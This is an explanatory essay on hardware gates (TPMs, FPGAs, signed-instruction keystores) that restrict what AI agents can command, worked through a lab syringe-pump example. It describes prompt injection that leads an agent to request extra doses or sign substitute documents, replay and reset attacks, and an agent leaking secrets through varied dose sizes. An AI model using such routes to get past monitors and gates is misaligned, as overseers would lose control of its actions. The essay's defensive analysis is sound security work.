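# Hardware gates for AI-issued instructions: what TPMs and FPGAs can verify and restrict

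## What a hardware gate is and what it has to withstand

A hardware gate is a physical component that sits between an AI system and something the AI system can command, and that can block an instruction before it takes effect. An instruction is any message that would make another system act, such as a request to sign a file, a tool call that starts a computing job, or a command to a motor. Ordinary programs can check instructions too, but they share a computer with the software they restrain. *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (Osborn and Challener, 2013) explains that antivirus programs fail because malware running with the same privileges can switch them off, which is the standard reason for moving the check elsewhere.

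Two kinds of chip recur in the designs. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip that keeps cryptographic keys and records which software a machine loaded. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose owner configures its circuits by loading a file. Of the two, only the FPGA can physically block a message.

### From "dispense 5 mL" to a moving piston

In a hypothetical laboratory, a language model runs experiments and controls a syringe pump through an ordinary computer. The laboratory allows doses of up to 10 mL. When the plan calls for reagent in a flask, the model produces the line of text "dispense 5 mL".

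The model outputs only text, which other software must turn into a command for the pump. The agent program is the conventional software that feeds the model its inputs and acts on its outputs. It reads the line of text, recognises a request to use the pump and calls a function in the pump maker's library. The library turns the request into a few bytes in the pump's command format. The operating system passes those bytes to the driver, which is software specific to this device, and the driver writes them to the port where the pump's cable is connected. A small controller inside the pump reads the bytes and turns the motor.

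Every program on that route handles the number 5, and any of them could change it to 50 without the pump detecting the change. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes the same weakness in accelerators that run machine-learning workloads on small embedded chips. The processor fills in a few registers (where the inputs are, where the result goes, how large the matrices are) and then sets a start bit, and the accelerator runs whatever the registers contain. It accepts each write separately and cannot check whether the writes belong together. A pump with this kind of interface would take a volume, a speed and a start signal as separate writes, and one altered write would be enough to spoil the experiment.

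A gate could be placed at several points on the route. A check inside the agent program has access to the whole conversation, including what the scientist asked for, but anyone who takes over the agent program also controls the check. A check in the driver still works if the agent program is hijacked, but not if the operating system is compromised. A separate chip on the cable still works in both cases, but it receives only bytes, which don't show why anyone wanted 5 mL. The position that is hardest to subvert therefore has the least information about the instruction's purpose. The usual solution is for a separate party, the authority, to judge the instruction with more context and approve it in a form that the chip can verify.

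In another arrangement, the security chip holds a cryptographic signing key instead of sitting on the cable, and every instruction to the pump must be signed with that key. This works only if the pump itself checks signatures and ignores any instruction without a valid one.

### Authentic is not the same as permitted

When a gate receives an instruction such as "dispense 5 mL", it has to check who issued it, whether it arrived unaltered and only once, and whether the laboratory permits it. A few standard cryptographic tools handle the first two checks well.

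A digital signature is a value that the holder of a private key computes over a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed exactly those bytes. A message authentication code is similar, but the sender and receiver share a single secret key, so either of them could have produced the code. El-Hadedy's gate uses such a code, called a tag. With either method, the check fails if an attacker changes one digit of the message.

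Neither tool, on its own, stops a replay. An attacker who records a signed "dispense 5 mL" command can send it forty times and deliver 200 mL, because the signature remains valid. The remedy is to include a value that makes each message usable only once, such as a nonce or a counter. A nonce is a value that is never repeated; for instance, the receiver can send out a fresh random number and accept only a reply that includes it. A counter is a number that only goes up. The sender puts the next number in each message, and the receiver rejects any message whose number is no higher than the last one it accepted. The sender has to sign the number along with the rest of the message, or an attacker could renumber an old message.

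Even when the cryptography works correctly, an instruction to "dispense 500 mL" with a valid signature and a fresh counter can overflow the flask. The signature shows only that someone with the key signed the instruction. Deciding whether 500 mL should be dispensed requires a rule about volumes or a person to ask.

*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) describes how this happens with AI agents. Once an agent has an open session with a key-holding chip, the chip signs any request that comes through the session. It cannot distinguish a request the operator wanted from one that a stranger planted in an email the agent read. Security engineers call such a component a confused deputy because someone who lacks its authority can induce it to act for them.

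Identity checks have the same limit. As *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out, an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model or operating in a manipulated environment. The credentials show only that someone with access to the key issued the instruction, which may be less than the laboratory wanted to know.

A list of programs allowed to communicate with the pump therefore also does little good here, since the agent program is on it. El-Hadedy makes this point about accelerators, where the software that alters an address or resends a job is the same software that operates the accelerator and is authorized to use the connection. The useful test is whether the authority approved this particular job and whether that approval has already been used.

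### What a TPM holds, and what it leaves alone

The TPM is cheaper and more familiar than the FPGA. Osborn and Challener report that its designers aimed to add no more than a dollar to the price of a PC, and that most business PCs and laptops from the decade before 2013 had one. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, writes the standard. Some TPMs are separate chips on the motherboard, and others are code that runs on the main processor in a protected mode.

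A TPM keeps private keys where the computer's software cannot read them. It has little storage, so when a program asks for a new key, the TPM generates one, encrypts it under a root key that stays inside the chip, and gives the program the encrypted key to store. To get data signed, the program passes the encrypted key back with the data. The TPM decrypts the key internally and returns only the signature. A thief who copies the laboratory's disk gets encrypted keys that are useless on any other machine, unless the creator of a key chose to make it movable.

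The chip also has a set of Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs), which record what software the machine loaded. Software cannot set a PCR to a value of its choice. It can only extend it:

PCR_new = H(PCR_old ‖ m)

Here m is the fingerprint of the next piece of software, ‖ joins two values end to end, and H is a hash function, which reduces data of any length to a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly forge. In a measured boot, each piece of code that runs after power-on computes the fingerprint of the next piece and extends a PCR with it before starting that piece. The final value therefore depends on every piece and on their order. Malware that loads late can extend the register further, but it cannot find an input that restores the value for a clean machine.

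Two uses of the PCRs matter for gates. The first is a condition on a key. Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) describes private keys that the TPM will use for signing only while chosen PCRs hold specific values, so the laboratory could tie the pump-signing key to an approved version of the agent software. TPM 2.0 also lets the creator of a key combine conditions with "and" and "or", for example that Alice or Bob may use it, each with a password and a smart card. (The consortium keeps revising the standard; Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* page lists Version 185, of March 2026, as the latest.)

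The second use is the quote, with which a machine proves its state to another party. This kind of proof is called attestation. A server sends the machine a nonce. The TPM hashes the PCR values together with the nonce and signs the result with a key reserved for this purpose. Software on the machine carries the signed answer back to the server, which compares it with the expected values. An attacker may control that software but cannot forge the signature, and cannot reuse an old quote because it contains the wrong nonce.

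Osborn and Challener call the TPM a "passive chip", one that responds only to commands from the platform's software. Infineon (2008), a TPM manufacturer, listed the idea that the TPM measures, monitors or controls anything as a common misconception. Host software makes the measurements and sends them to the TPM, which cannot verify what that software measured. The whole record therefore depends on the first piece of code measuring and reporting correctly, so the manufacturer should write-protect that code. The Trusted Computing Group calls such components roots of trust and defines them as components that must be trusted because their misbehaviour cannot be detected.

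PCRs also describe software only at the moment the machine loads it. If an attacker hijacks the approved agent program an hour later, for example through a flaw in how it reads files, the PCRs keep their approved values and the pump-signing key remains available.

No traffic between the computer and the pump passes through a TPM. The Trusted Computing Group said in 2008 that the chip "cannot control the software that is running on a PC" and that other applications set and apply the policies. Its 2019 specification adds that the TPM is not a system's trusted computing base, meaning the set of components that must all work correctly for the security policy to hold. The TPM lets an outside party find out whether someone has compromised that base. The group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) explains that this verifier has to grant or withhold privileges according to the result, and that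 merely logging results does nothing for security. The group's marketing claims much more than the specification supports: an October 2026 blog post on AI in edge devices credits TPMs with "robust protection at every layer".

For the pump, a TPM can protect the signing key from theft, withhold the key if the machine started the wrong software, and report which software the machine started. The TPM cannot stop a program from writing a command directly to the pump's port.

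### What an FPGA adds, and the catch

An FPGA leaves the factory as a grid of small logic blocks and wires with no particular function. A configuration file, or bitstream, determines what each block computes and how the wires connect the blocks. Once the file is loaded, the chip behaves like a purpose-built circuit. It has no operating system and no stored program for an attacker to divert, unless the designer builds a processor out of the logic blocks.

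A circuit can also sit on the only wire between a computer and the device it controls, which software cannot do. If the cable from the computer ends at the FPGA, and a second cable runs from the FPGA to the pump, every command crosses the FPGA whatever the computer's software does. El-Hadedy does this inside a single chip that combines a processor with programmable logic. The gate sits between the processor and the accelerator's registers, and the processor has no other path to them. After checking a complete job, the gate writes the registers itself.

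Yao, Seyed Talebi and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Trust with Exclusively-Used Physically-Isolated Hardware*, apply the idea of exclusive wiring to a whole smartphone. In their design, each input or output device has its own small processor and memory, and only that processor can program it. They built a prototype on a board that combines a processor with an FPGA. The programs they wrote for it include one that runs an insulin pump, though they emulated the pump and the glucose monitor. They avoided the memory-protection units that ordinarily keep programs apart, because the rest of the system would have to trust whichever component set those units.

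Because the gate is programmable, anyone who can load a new configuration can load one that connects the computer directly to the pump. Even a reset may be enough to defeat the gate. In El-Hadedy's design, a reset clears the gate's secret key, the lock that protects the key from replacement, and the memory of past jobs. An attacker could then install their own key and approve anything. El-Hadedy therefore requires that untrusted software have no control over the reset, the clock or the configuration, and states that the gate does not enforce this, so the platform around it must. A chip with circuits fixed at manufacture would avoid the problem, but nobody could correct a mistake in it.

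### The reference monitor

The criteria for judging a gate long predate AI agents. In 1972 the United States Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and a panel studied how to make that safe. Earlier defences had aimed to keep outsiders out, but the panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), concentrated on a malicious user who has legitimate access and can run their own programs. An AI agent with access to a pump is in much the same position as that user.

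The panel's answer was the reference monitor: a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a piece of data or a device against a list of what that program may do. Anderson set three requirements for it:

- It must resist tampering.
- The system must invoke it on every access.
- It must be small enough that people can analyse and test it completely.

The report applied these requirements to a real machine, the Honeywell 635. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which looks like a reference monitor. But programs needed the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended while it worked on a user's behalf, so the system did not always invoke the check. The operating system itself also failed as a monitor, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many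 to analyse, and several break-in exercises had already succeeded against it.

The same test can be applied to the pump. Commands can bypass a gate on the cable if the pump also accepts them over wireless. An FPGA gate is only as tamper-proof as the control over its configuration. A person can exhaustively check a circuit that contains a volume limit and a counter, but not a second language model that judges whether an instruction sounds reasonable. A TPM by itself fails the requirement of constant use, because software can run without calling it. It becomes part of a reference monitor when the pump accepts only signed instructions.

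Yao and colleagues give a more modern argument for keeping components small. They distinguish components that only need to work correctly on well-formed input from those that have to withstand deliberately hostile input, and they argue that complex components rarely withstand it. A gate belongs to the second group because hostile software will send it messages.

Anderson also made clear that the reference monitor assumes that the hardware works and that something else has identified the users, guarded the building and protected the communication lines. Attackers can target a gate through any of these assumptions.

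### Five levels of compromise

Every guarantee about a gate depends on an assumption about how much of the system the attacker already controls. The software stack here means all the software between the model and the gate: the agent program, libraries, operating system, drivers and firmware (the low-level code that starts the machine and runs inside its devices).

| Level | What the attacker controls | What that means for the pump |
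| --- | --- | --- |
| Misled model | Some of the text that the model reads | A sentence planted in a downloaded protocol leads the model to ask for 50 mL. All the software works as designed. |
| Compromised agent program | The agent program and its credentials | The program can change 5 mL to 50, repeat a dose, invent instructions that the model never produced, and request signatures in the agent's name. |
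| Compromised operating system | Every ordinary program, the drivers, the ports and the memory | The attacker can write to the pump's port directly and copy any key that a program holds in memory. A key inside a TPM stays there, but the attacker can ask the TPM to use it. |
| Compromised firmware or FPGA configuration | The code that runs before the operating system, or the gate's own circuit | False measurements can make a tampered machine look clean to the TPM, or a new configuration can replace the gate with one that passes everything. |
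| Physical access | The computer, the cables and the pump | The attacker can unplug the pump from the gate and connect another computer, or tap the wires between chips. |

The upper rows of this table are routine for an agent that reads email, and the lower rows are also plausible. Writing in 2022, Yao and colleagues counted about 1,500 vulnerabilities reported since 2016 in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. Osborn and Challener note that malware targeting firmware and start-up code was one reason for developing the TPM.

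Research designs defend against different attacks, which makes their results hard to compare at a glance. Stopping every attack that works by misleading the model, for example, is not evidence that a design can withstand a compromised operating system. Sambrook and Sovio defend against a manipulated or hallucinating model and a malicious tool server, but not against a compromised operating-system kernel or physical attacks on the chip that holds the keys. El-Hadedy assumes that once the machine has booted and trusted software has set up the gate, everything outside the processor's secure mode may be hostile, including the operating system and drivers. Physical attacks, side channels (leaks through timing or power use) and deliberately induced hardware faults are out of scope. In *AgenTEE* (2026), a design for running agents on users' own devices, the companies that supply the model and the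 agent distrust the device's ordinary software, while everyone trusts the processor's security hardware and firmware.

### Where the bad instruction began

A pump may receive a command for 50 mL because the software stack changed the model's output from 5 mL, or because the model itself output 50 mL, either by mistake or because someone misled it. The bytes on the cable are identical in both cases, but different checks catch them.

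If the stack changed the number, the gate needs something to compare it with. The authority signs an approval for 5 mL, and the gate can detect that 50 does not match without any knowledge of chemistry. If the model itself asked for 50, an integrity check will pass the request because nothing altered it. The laboratory's 10 mL limit, or a person who reviews the request, has to catch that error. But the limit would not catch a compromised driver that turns 5 mL into 8, which may still ruin the experiment, so a gate meant to handle both kinds of fault needs both kinds of check.

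A model cannot sign its own instructions to make tampering detectable, because it produces only text and holds no key. The software that receives the text adds the signature, which proves at most that this software signed something. An attacker who controls the agent program can get that signature for any instruction. El-Hadedy therefore puts the authority on a separate board, with a key that the submitting software does not hold. This separation does not determine which requests the authority should approve. If it approved every request, it would sign a misled model's instruction for 50 mL as well as the intended one for 5 mL.

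Some failures are beyond both checks. El-Hadedy observes that fixing the addresses in an approved job fixes where the accelerator reads, but does not ensure that the right data are stored there. Likewise, a gate can ensure that the pump delivers 5 mL, but not that the syringe holds the right reagent. A gate also cannot guarantee that an instruction arrives. Hostile software can hold back an approved dose, and under El-Hadedy's counter rule that dose can never run once the gate has released a later one. El-Hadedy leaves such denial of service out of scope, which is reasonable for a matrix multiplication. But a missing dose can harm a patient on an insulin pump, as can an extra one, so Yao and colleagues built in a limited guarantee of access. Once a program has been granted a connection to a device, the system's resource manager cannot take it back until an agreed time or number of messages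 has run out.

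## What can be proved about a gate, and what cannot

A gate does far less than the AI system it restrains, so researchers can prove things about it that they can't prove about a language model. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) states the most direct result of this kind, a theorem that no model output can cause an action the gate's policy denies. The theorem is correct, but its guarantee depends largely on its conditions, and hardware can meet only some of them.

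### The Command Gate theorem

Bhattarai and Vu point out that a language model receives its operator's instructions, the user's request and any downloaded documents as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), and nothing in it reliably marks who wrote which part. Even a label such as "system message" is just text, so an attacker can type it into a document. Bhattarai and Vu conclude that training can make a model less likely to obey planted text but cannot guarantee that it never will.

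The proof sketch for this is loose, since a digital signature is also text and is extremely hard to forge. But a signature works because an exact procedure checks it, and a model that judges text by how it reads does not run one. So the practical conclusion that the decision belongs outside the model still holds.

In their design, the model can only choose from a finite list of action types. For the pump, the list might contain Dispense(volume), Stop and ReadLevel. They write the whole scheme as

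F = (A, T, P, σ)

where A is the set of action types, T fixes what kind of value each parameter takes (a volume must be a number), P is the set of policy rules, and σ is the function that applies those rules:

σ : A × T × Context → {allow, deny}

The context includes facts such as who is asking and what the current session may do. An instruction then goes through three phases:

1. **Propose.** The model writes an action in the fixed format, such as Dispense(5 mL).
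2. **Decide.** An ordinary program, with no language model in it, computes σ.
3. **Execute.** If the answer is "allow", a trusted program called an adapter translates the action into a real command. The model never writes the pump's bytes itself.

The theorem's only condition is that σ is correctly implemented, by which Bhattarai and Vu mean that it is deterministic, is applied to every action, and is not a language model. If so, no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that is outside A or for which σ returns "deny".

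The pump cannot carry out an action that σ denies, because every action passes through the gate and the gate releases an action only if σ returns "allow". The pump also cannot carry out an action outside the list, because the adapter has no translation for it. The proof does not depend on the model's ability, so it holds for a model of any intelligence.

The guarantee also holds for a gate that denies everything, and for a gate whose owner mistakenly typed 500 mL instead of 10 mL. Bhattarai and Vu distinguish authorization security, which means that forbidden actions don't happen, from overall safety, and they point out that a user with permission to send emails can still send a harmful one. They also propose usability targets for a gate, which should block fewer than 5% of legitimate actions and add a median delay of less than 50 milliseconds.

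### Which premises hardware can supply

Bhattarai and Vu consider attackers who control some of what the model reads, which is the misled-model level. Their gate is software, and its trusted computing base consists of a parser, a policy engine, a component that tracks where information came from, the adapters and a log. If these programs share a computer with the agent, an attacker who controls the operating system can rewrite σ in memory or bypass it, and then the theorem's premises are false.

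Hardware can help most with complete mediation, the premise that every action passes through the gate. An FPGA on the pump's only cable provides this, and a TPM signing key does much the same if the pump rejects unsigned commands. A separate chip also keeps σ out of the attacker's reach, although attackers have broken security hardware too. A simple limit check in a circuit is deterministic, and at least one real gate has a machine-checked proof.

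Moving the gate into hardware also exposes two assumptions that are easy to overlook in the software version. One is that the adapter can be trusted. In the three-phase protocol, the adapter translates the instruction into the pump's own format after the check, so on a compromised computer the gate could approve 5 mL and the driver could then write 50 mL. A hardware gate therefore has to check the final bytes or, as in El-Hadedy's design, write them itself.

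A gate can also be given false context. Suppose the policy allows 50 mL when a supervisor is logged in, and the gate learns from the computer who is logged in. An attacker who controls the computer can then tell the gate that a supervisor is logged in. Determinism doesn't prevent this, because the gate will compute the same wrong result every time. A hardware gate should therefore rely only on facts that it holds itself, such as a counter value, or that the authority has signed.

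No chip can make the policy correct, so someone has to decide that 10 mL is the right limit. Bhattarai and Vu concede that no algorithm can decide in general whether an arbitrary action is safe. They instead enforce conservative, human-written rules and accept that the gate will sometimes block legitimate work.

### What any monitor can enforce

Even a perfectly built gate can enforce only some policies. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which policies a mechanism can enforce if it watches a system step by step and stops it when the next step would break the policy. Schneider calls such mechanisms execution monitors, and they include reference monitors, firewalls and most hardware enforcement. An execution monitor has a record of what has happened so far, but no information about what the system will do later or might have done instead.

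Write e for an execution, meaning the full and possibly endless record of a system's steps, and let p(e) be true if that execution is acceptable. Schneider showed that a monitor can enforce a policy only if it meets three conditions:

1. The policy judges each execution on its own. A system complies exactly when p(e) is true for every execution e that it can produce.
2. If p is false for some finite record, it stays false however that record continues. The system might halt at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a violation pass in the hope that later steps will put it right.
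3. If p(e) is false, then p is already false for some finite beginning of e. Otherwise the monitor would never reach a point at which to act.

Policies that meet all three are called safety properties, and they have the form "this bad thing never happens". "Safety" is a technical term here, so "never dispense more than 10 mL in one command" is a safety property whether or not 10 mL is a safe amount.

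"Every approved dose eventually arrives" is not a safety property, because a dose missing from the record so far could still arrive later. Schneider's example is a customer who has paid for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else before delivering, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

Confidentiality fails for a different reason. Suppose the agent has read a secret formula and leaks it to someone watching the pump by dispensing 4.9 mL for a zero and 5.1 mL for a one. A dose of 5.1 mL is a leak only if the agent would have chosen 4.9 mL had the secret been different, and a single run can't show what it would have done. The gate could enforce a stricter rule that permits only identical doses on a fixed schedule. That would leave the agent no choices it could use to encode a message, but it would also rule out most experiments.

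The deadline "The patient never waits more than ten minutes for insulin" is a safety property, since ten minutes without a dose is a finite record of a violation. But no monitor can enforce it, because time keeps passing after the monitor halts the program. Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passage of time. Yao and colleagues' limited guarantee of access avoids the problem because it only forbids early disconnection, which a monitor can enforce. The guarantee does not ensure that the program sends the dose.

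Schneider's monitors halt the whole system, whereas a gate usually refuses one instruction and waits for the next. He found that letting the monitor report a violation to the program, so that the program can try a different step, does not enlarge the class of enforceable policies. A gate that can hold instructions and release them later can enforce more policies. For example, it could hold an order for acid until the order for the neutralising base arrives, then release both.

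Someone also has to translate the intended rule into terms that the monitor can check. Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The rule works only if the definition of "send" covers every way of sending, including obscure ones deep in the system. A syringe pump poses the same problem. It may have separate commands for filling the tube and flushing it, both of which move liquid. It may also let the user enter the syringe's diameter, which it uses to calculate how far to push the piston. A gate that checks volumes but not diameters would approve "5 mL" even if a wrong diameter made the pump deliver several times that amount.

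### Twenty doses of 5 mL

A limit on each command is easy to write but also to get around. If the limit is 10 mL, twenty commands for 5 mL all pass and together put 100 mL into the flask. A misled model or a bug that repeats a step could cause this, even without a skilled attacker.

If the flask holds 60 mL, the laboratory might set a total of 50 mL, and the gate can enforce it by keeping a running total R that starts at zero. For each command to dispense a volume v, the gate applies this rule:

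allow if 0 < v ≤ 10 and R + v ≤ 50, and then set R to R + v

After ten doses R is 50, and the gate refuses the eleventh. A simple induction proves that the limit always holds. R starts below the limit, an allowed command leaves it at 50 or less, and a refused command leaves it unchanged, so no sequence of commands, however long, can push it over. Basin et al. note that rules like this, where the decision depends on earlier events, are a standard example of what a monitor can enforce.

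The small conditions in the rule matter. Suppose R is 50. If the gate accepted negative volumes, "dispense −50 mL" would bring the total back to zero. If the gate skipped the 10 mL check and stored the sum in eight bits, which can count only to 255, it would pass a command for 210 mL, because the sum of 260 would wrap around to 4.

Schneider observed that checking some safety properties takes unlimited memory, for instance when the check depends on a sum that can grow forever. The pump's total is capped at 50 mL, so in whole millilitres it fits in six bits. Deciding where to keep the total is harder. If a program on the computer holds it, an attacker who takes over the computer can reset it to zero. If the gate holds it but loses it when the power goes off, each restart allows another 50 mL. The gate therefore needs storage that survives a power cut, and it should record each dose before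 releasing it, so that an interruption leaves the total too high instead of too low. When the scientist changes the flask, the message resetting the total must come from the authority.

Two pumps that feed the same flask can together exceed its 50 mL limit. If each pump has its own gate that allows a total of 50 mL, the flask can receive 100 mL without either gate recording a violation. Schneider recommends splitting a policy among components when all the events relevant to each part occur at one component. The flask's limit depends on events at both pumps, so the laboratory should run both cables through one gate or limit each pump to 25 mL.

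Limits on running totals cannot prevent some harms. For example, one flask may contain water and another a chemical that reacts violently with the reagent in the syringe. For either flask, the gate receives "dispense 5 mL" with a valid approval and a running total of zero. A deterministic gate gives the same answer to the same inputs, so it either permits the violent reaction or blocks the harmless experiment, whatever policy it applies to those inputs.

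The only remedy is to give the gate more information. The laboratory could wire a thermometer to it, but the temperature rises only after the reaction has started, and the gate would then depend on the thermometer. Or the authority could refuse to sign until someone has confirmed what is in the flask, which works as long as that person is right.

### Hardware that demands a proof

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes a much more ambitious gate, secure hardware that would run a program or carry out an action only if it came with a mathematical proof that it meets a written specification. The paper calls such hardware a provable contract and proposes it for devices including drones, robots and DNA synthesis machines.

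The proposal depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Finding one can be extremely hard because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the proof's length. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for the MetaMath proof system that is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the proof's length. An untrusted or even hostile AI could therefore search for the proof and a small trusted device could verify it, since no AI, however intelligent, can produce a valid proof of a false statement. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the program and the proof, but never the checker.

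In the pump example, the agent would submit its program for the whole night's experiment, along with a proof that no path through the program dispenses more than 50 mL. The device would check the proof before the pump dispenses anything. Keeping a running total would also prevent the flask from overflowing, but it might stop the experiment at the eleventh dose, with a reaction half finished.

Schneider's limit also does not apply to a gate of this type. He excluded methods that analyse a program before it runs, because they can draw conclusions about all its possible executions, while a monitor observes only the current one. In principle, a proof could even cover the leak through dose sizes. However, the agent must commit in advance to a program in a form that permits proofs, so it cannot improvise one instruction at a time.

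Tegmark and Omohundro would also put such checks inside the chips that run AI models, so that a data centre's processors ran only programs with a certificate of safety. They see control over these chips and the factories that make them as a way to limit how fast the most advanced AI develops.

"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" argues that mathematical proof of safety is the only way to control AI that surpasses people in general ability. The argument relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since a computer has finitely many states, the paper argues, a safety property that has no proof must be possible to violate, and a powerful hostile AI may find a way to do it.

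This is right for a completely described finite machine, since one could in principle check every state. But the proof may be too long for anyone to find, and the description has to match the physical machine. The standard is also stricter than the one ordinary gates meet. An attacker could forge a signature by a lucky guess, and nobody has proved that no fast method of forging one exists. Security engineers rely on signatures anyway because the chance of a lucky guess is negligible, and they assume that no fast method exists because decades of attempts to find one have failed. Omohundro has since acknowledged that cryptographers treat such assumptions as extra axioms, and that a guarantee built on a false one can fail.

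Tegmark and Omohundro said in 2023 that their plan still lacked an automatic method for verifying large programs, a practical mathematical framework for proving things about physical devices, and proofs that tamper sensors detect every possible attack. People had written seL4, an entire operating-system kernel with a proof of its properties, but only with what they described as "gargantuan effort". In a talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a small step towards automation, which he called a toy example. His group used software to analyse a neural network trained to add numbers and write out the network's method as a Python program. They then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones absent from the training data.

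### Objections from the physical world

Formal verification means proving that a design meets a specification. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that it can deliver what Tegmark and Omohundro hope for. His main objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the harms people fear from AI happen in the physical world. His example is the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. NASA engineers used a verification tool to rule out design errors in every state the design could reach. This did not prove that the landing would succeed, or even that the computer had no faulty transistors. One analysis he cites attributes only about a fifth of the failure risk of Mars missions to software.

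Dickson also argues that many harms are too complicated to specify. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, one would need a model of its effects on a human body. A leading simulation in 2022 covered twenty minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation is even harder to specify, because a genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context. Dickson accepts that AI will get better at finding proofs, but he thinks the bottleneck is building the model and writing the specification, so faster provers would not remove it.

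Omohundro replied that Dickson had mistaken the aim, because nobody needs to prove which DNA sequences are dangerous. A synthesis machine could refuse any sequence without a digital signature from a responsible body, and the proof would cover only whether the machine ever makes an unsigned sequence. This is a good answer but also a large concession, because people would still decide which sequences are harmful and could make mistakes. The 2023 paper had proposed more, including biochemical design software that would produce only designs "provably safe for humans".

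Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a program can come with a proof that it never runs two motors against each other, because everything relevant is inside the system. But nobody knows how to prove that the program's messages won't trigger an undiscovered bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet, since the specification would have to describe that bug. Similarly, a proof can cover the pump's limits on volume but not the contents of the flask.

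Omohundro also argued that bridges stand for centuries because engineers follow tested rules, and that a computer could check that an AI's design follows them too. A critic objected that those rules work for builders who want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could probably satisfy every rule and still build in a fault. Omohundro agreed that present engineering rules would not withstand powerful adversaries, and said designers therefore need proofs covering every attack open to a specified class of adversary. The hard part is then specifying the class. Omohundro himself mentioned Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. A proof about a program's logic would normally assume that memory keeps the values written to it.

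Existing uses of verification suggest what is realistic for a gate. Participants in the discussion pointed to ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that researchers partly verified in 2015. The proof assumed that aircraft respond correctly to the system's advice and have no mechanical faults, and the researchers used simulation to study problems the proof had uncovered. In chip design, one team verified a circuit for dividing numbers in seven and a half hours of computing, but engineers still test whole processors largely by simulation. A gate that compares a few fields with stored values is far closer in size to the divider than to the processor. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) likes formal verification as part of a portfolio of methods but thinks many papers substantially over-claim for it.

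Dickson's last objection applies even to the simplest gate. A proof covers the gate's design, not the physical chip installed in the laboratory. The buyer cannot easily tell whether the chip matches the design or whether someone added a hidden connection at the factory, so Dickson concludes that such proofs would need intensive and continuous inspection to back them up. Omohundro proposes keeping verifiable records of each component's manufacture and maintenance, and adding sensors that erase the device's keys if anyone opens it. Attestation helps with part of the problem, but it cannot detect a second cable to the pump.

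## Keeping the signing key in a TPM

A gate on the pump's cable fails if someone connects a second cable. Signed instructions avoid that weakness, because the pump rejects unsigned commands whichever cable they arrive on. The laboratory then has to control what the key signs. A TPM prevents theft of the key, but it will normally sign for any program that can unlock the key. Sambrook and Sovio, at Huawei, built a system for this problem, designed for agents that sign documents and code, and then attacked the system themselves.

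### Five layers in front of the key

Software agents already sign code changes, certify documents and log in to servers. Their private keys are usually stored in files or settings that any program the agent starts can read. Companies can instead keep the keys in a software vault, or supply them to an isolated container only when needed. Sambrook and Sovio object that the key is still in ordinary memory while in use, and a program with enough privileges can copy it from there. Anyone who steals the key this way can then sign from any machine.

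They instead keep the key in a hardware keystore, a general term that covers TPMs, smart cards and the larger security modules found in data centres. Programs reach all of these through a standard interface called PKCS#11. A program refers to the key by a number, sends the data and gets back a signature. The agent reaches the keystore through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting language models to tools, so that signing becomes one more tool the agent can call. Because the keystore would sign whatever a misled agent sent it, a request has to pass four layers of checks before it reaches the fifth layer, the keystore itself:

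1. The operator registers the agent in advance, with a list of the tools it may use. An unregistered program cannot open a session.
2. Each conversation gets a short-lived encrypted token. It contains the user's request word for word, an expiry time and a maximum number of signatures, and the agent cannot change any of them.
3. Ordinary code, with no language model in it, checks the request against the list and the signature limit. It also compares the document with one the operator approved beforehand.
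4. A second, smaller language model judges whether the proposed signature fits the user's request. It works from facts such as the file name and size and never reads the document.
5. The keystore signs the data and returns only the signature.

The third layer compares the document with a hash committed in advance. Before the agent reads anything, the operator's software hashes the document the operator wants signed and stores the result in the checking program. The agent has no tool for changing this stored hash. When the agent later requests a signature, the program hashes the document it received and refuses the request if the two hashes differ. This check takes less than a millisecond. If a planted email persuades the agent to submit a different contract, the hashes won't match and the program will refuse the request.

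Sambrook and Sovio think the idea applies well beyond documents. For instance, an operator could commit the amount and recipient of a payment before the agent reads the invoice. The operator must make the commitment before the agent sees untrusted text, and the check must test the action itself, not the agent's explanation for it.

A commitment is possible only if someone knows the exact action in advance. The hash can be computed at once if a programmer has reviewed a correction and asks the agent to apply it, but not if the programmer asks the agent to find and fix a bug, because nobody has written the fix yet. In the laboratory, "dispense 5 mL" can be committed but "add acid until the solution turns pink" cannot, because nobody knows what volume that will take.

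When there is no commitment, the system asks a person, and it treats silence as a refusal. It also asks a person whenever the agent has fetched a web page during the session, since the page may have influenced what the agent wants to sign. The prototype holds one committed hash at a time, and each new one replaces the last, so a series of twenty doses would need twenty commitments, one after another.

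### What happened under attack

For their main test, Sambrook and Sovio used an attack from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for planted instructions. The attack is a message written to look like an important note from the user, with an instruction to do something else before the task. They tested three signing tasks, such as reading a contract and then signing it, and gave the attacker four goals. Two were to get a substitute document signed, one was to get an extra document signed before the task began, and one was to make the agent print the private key.

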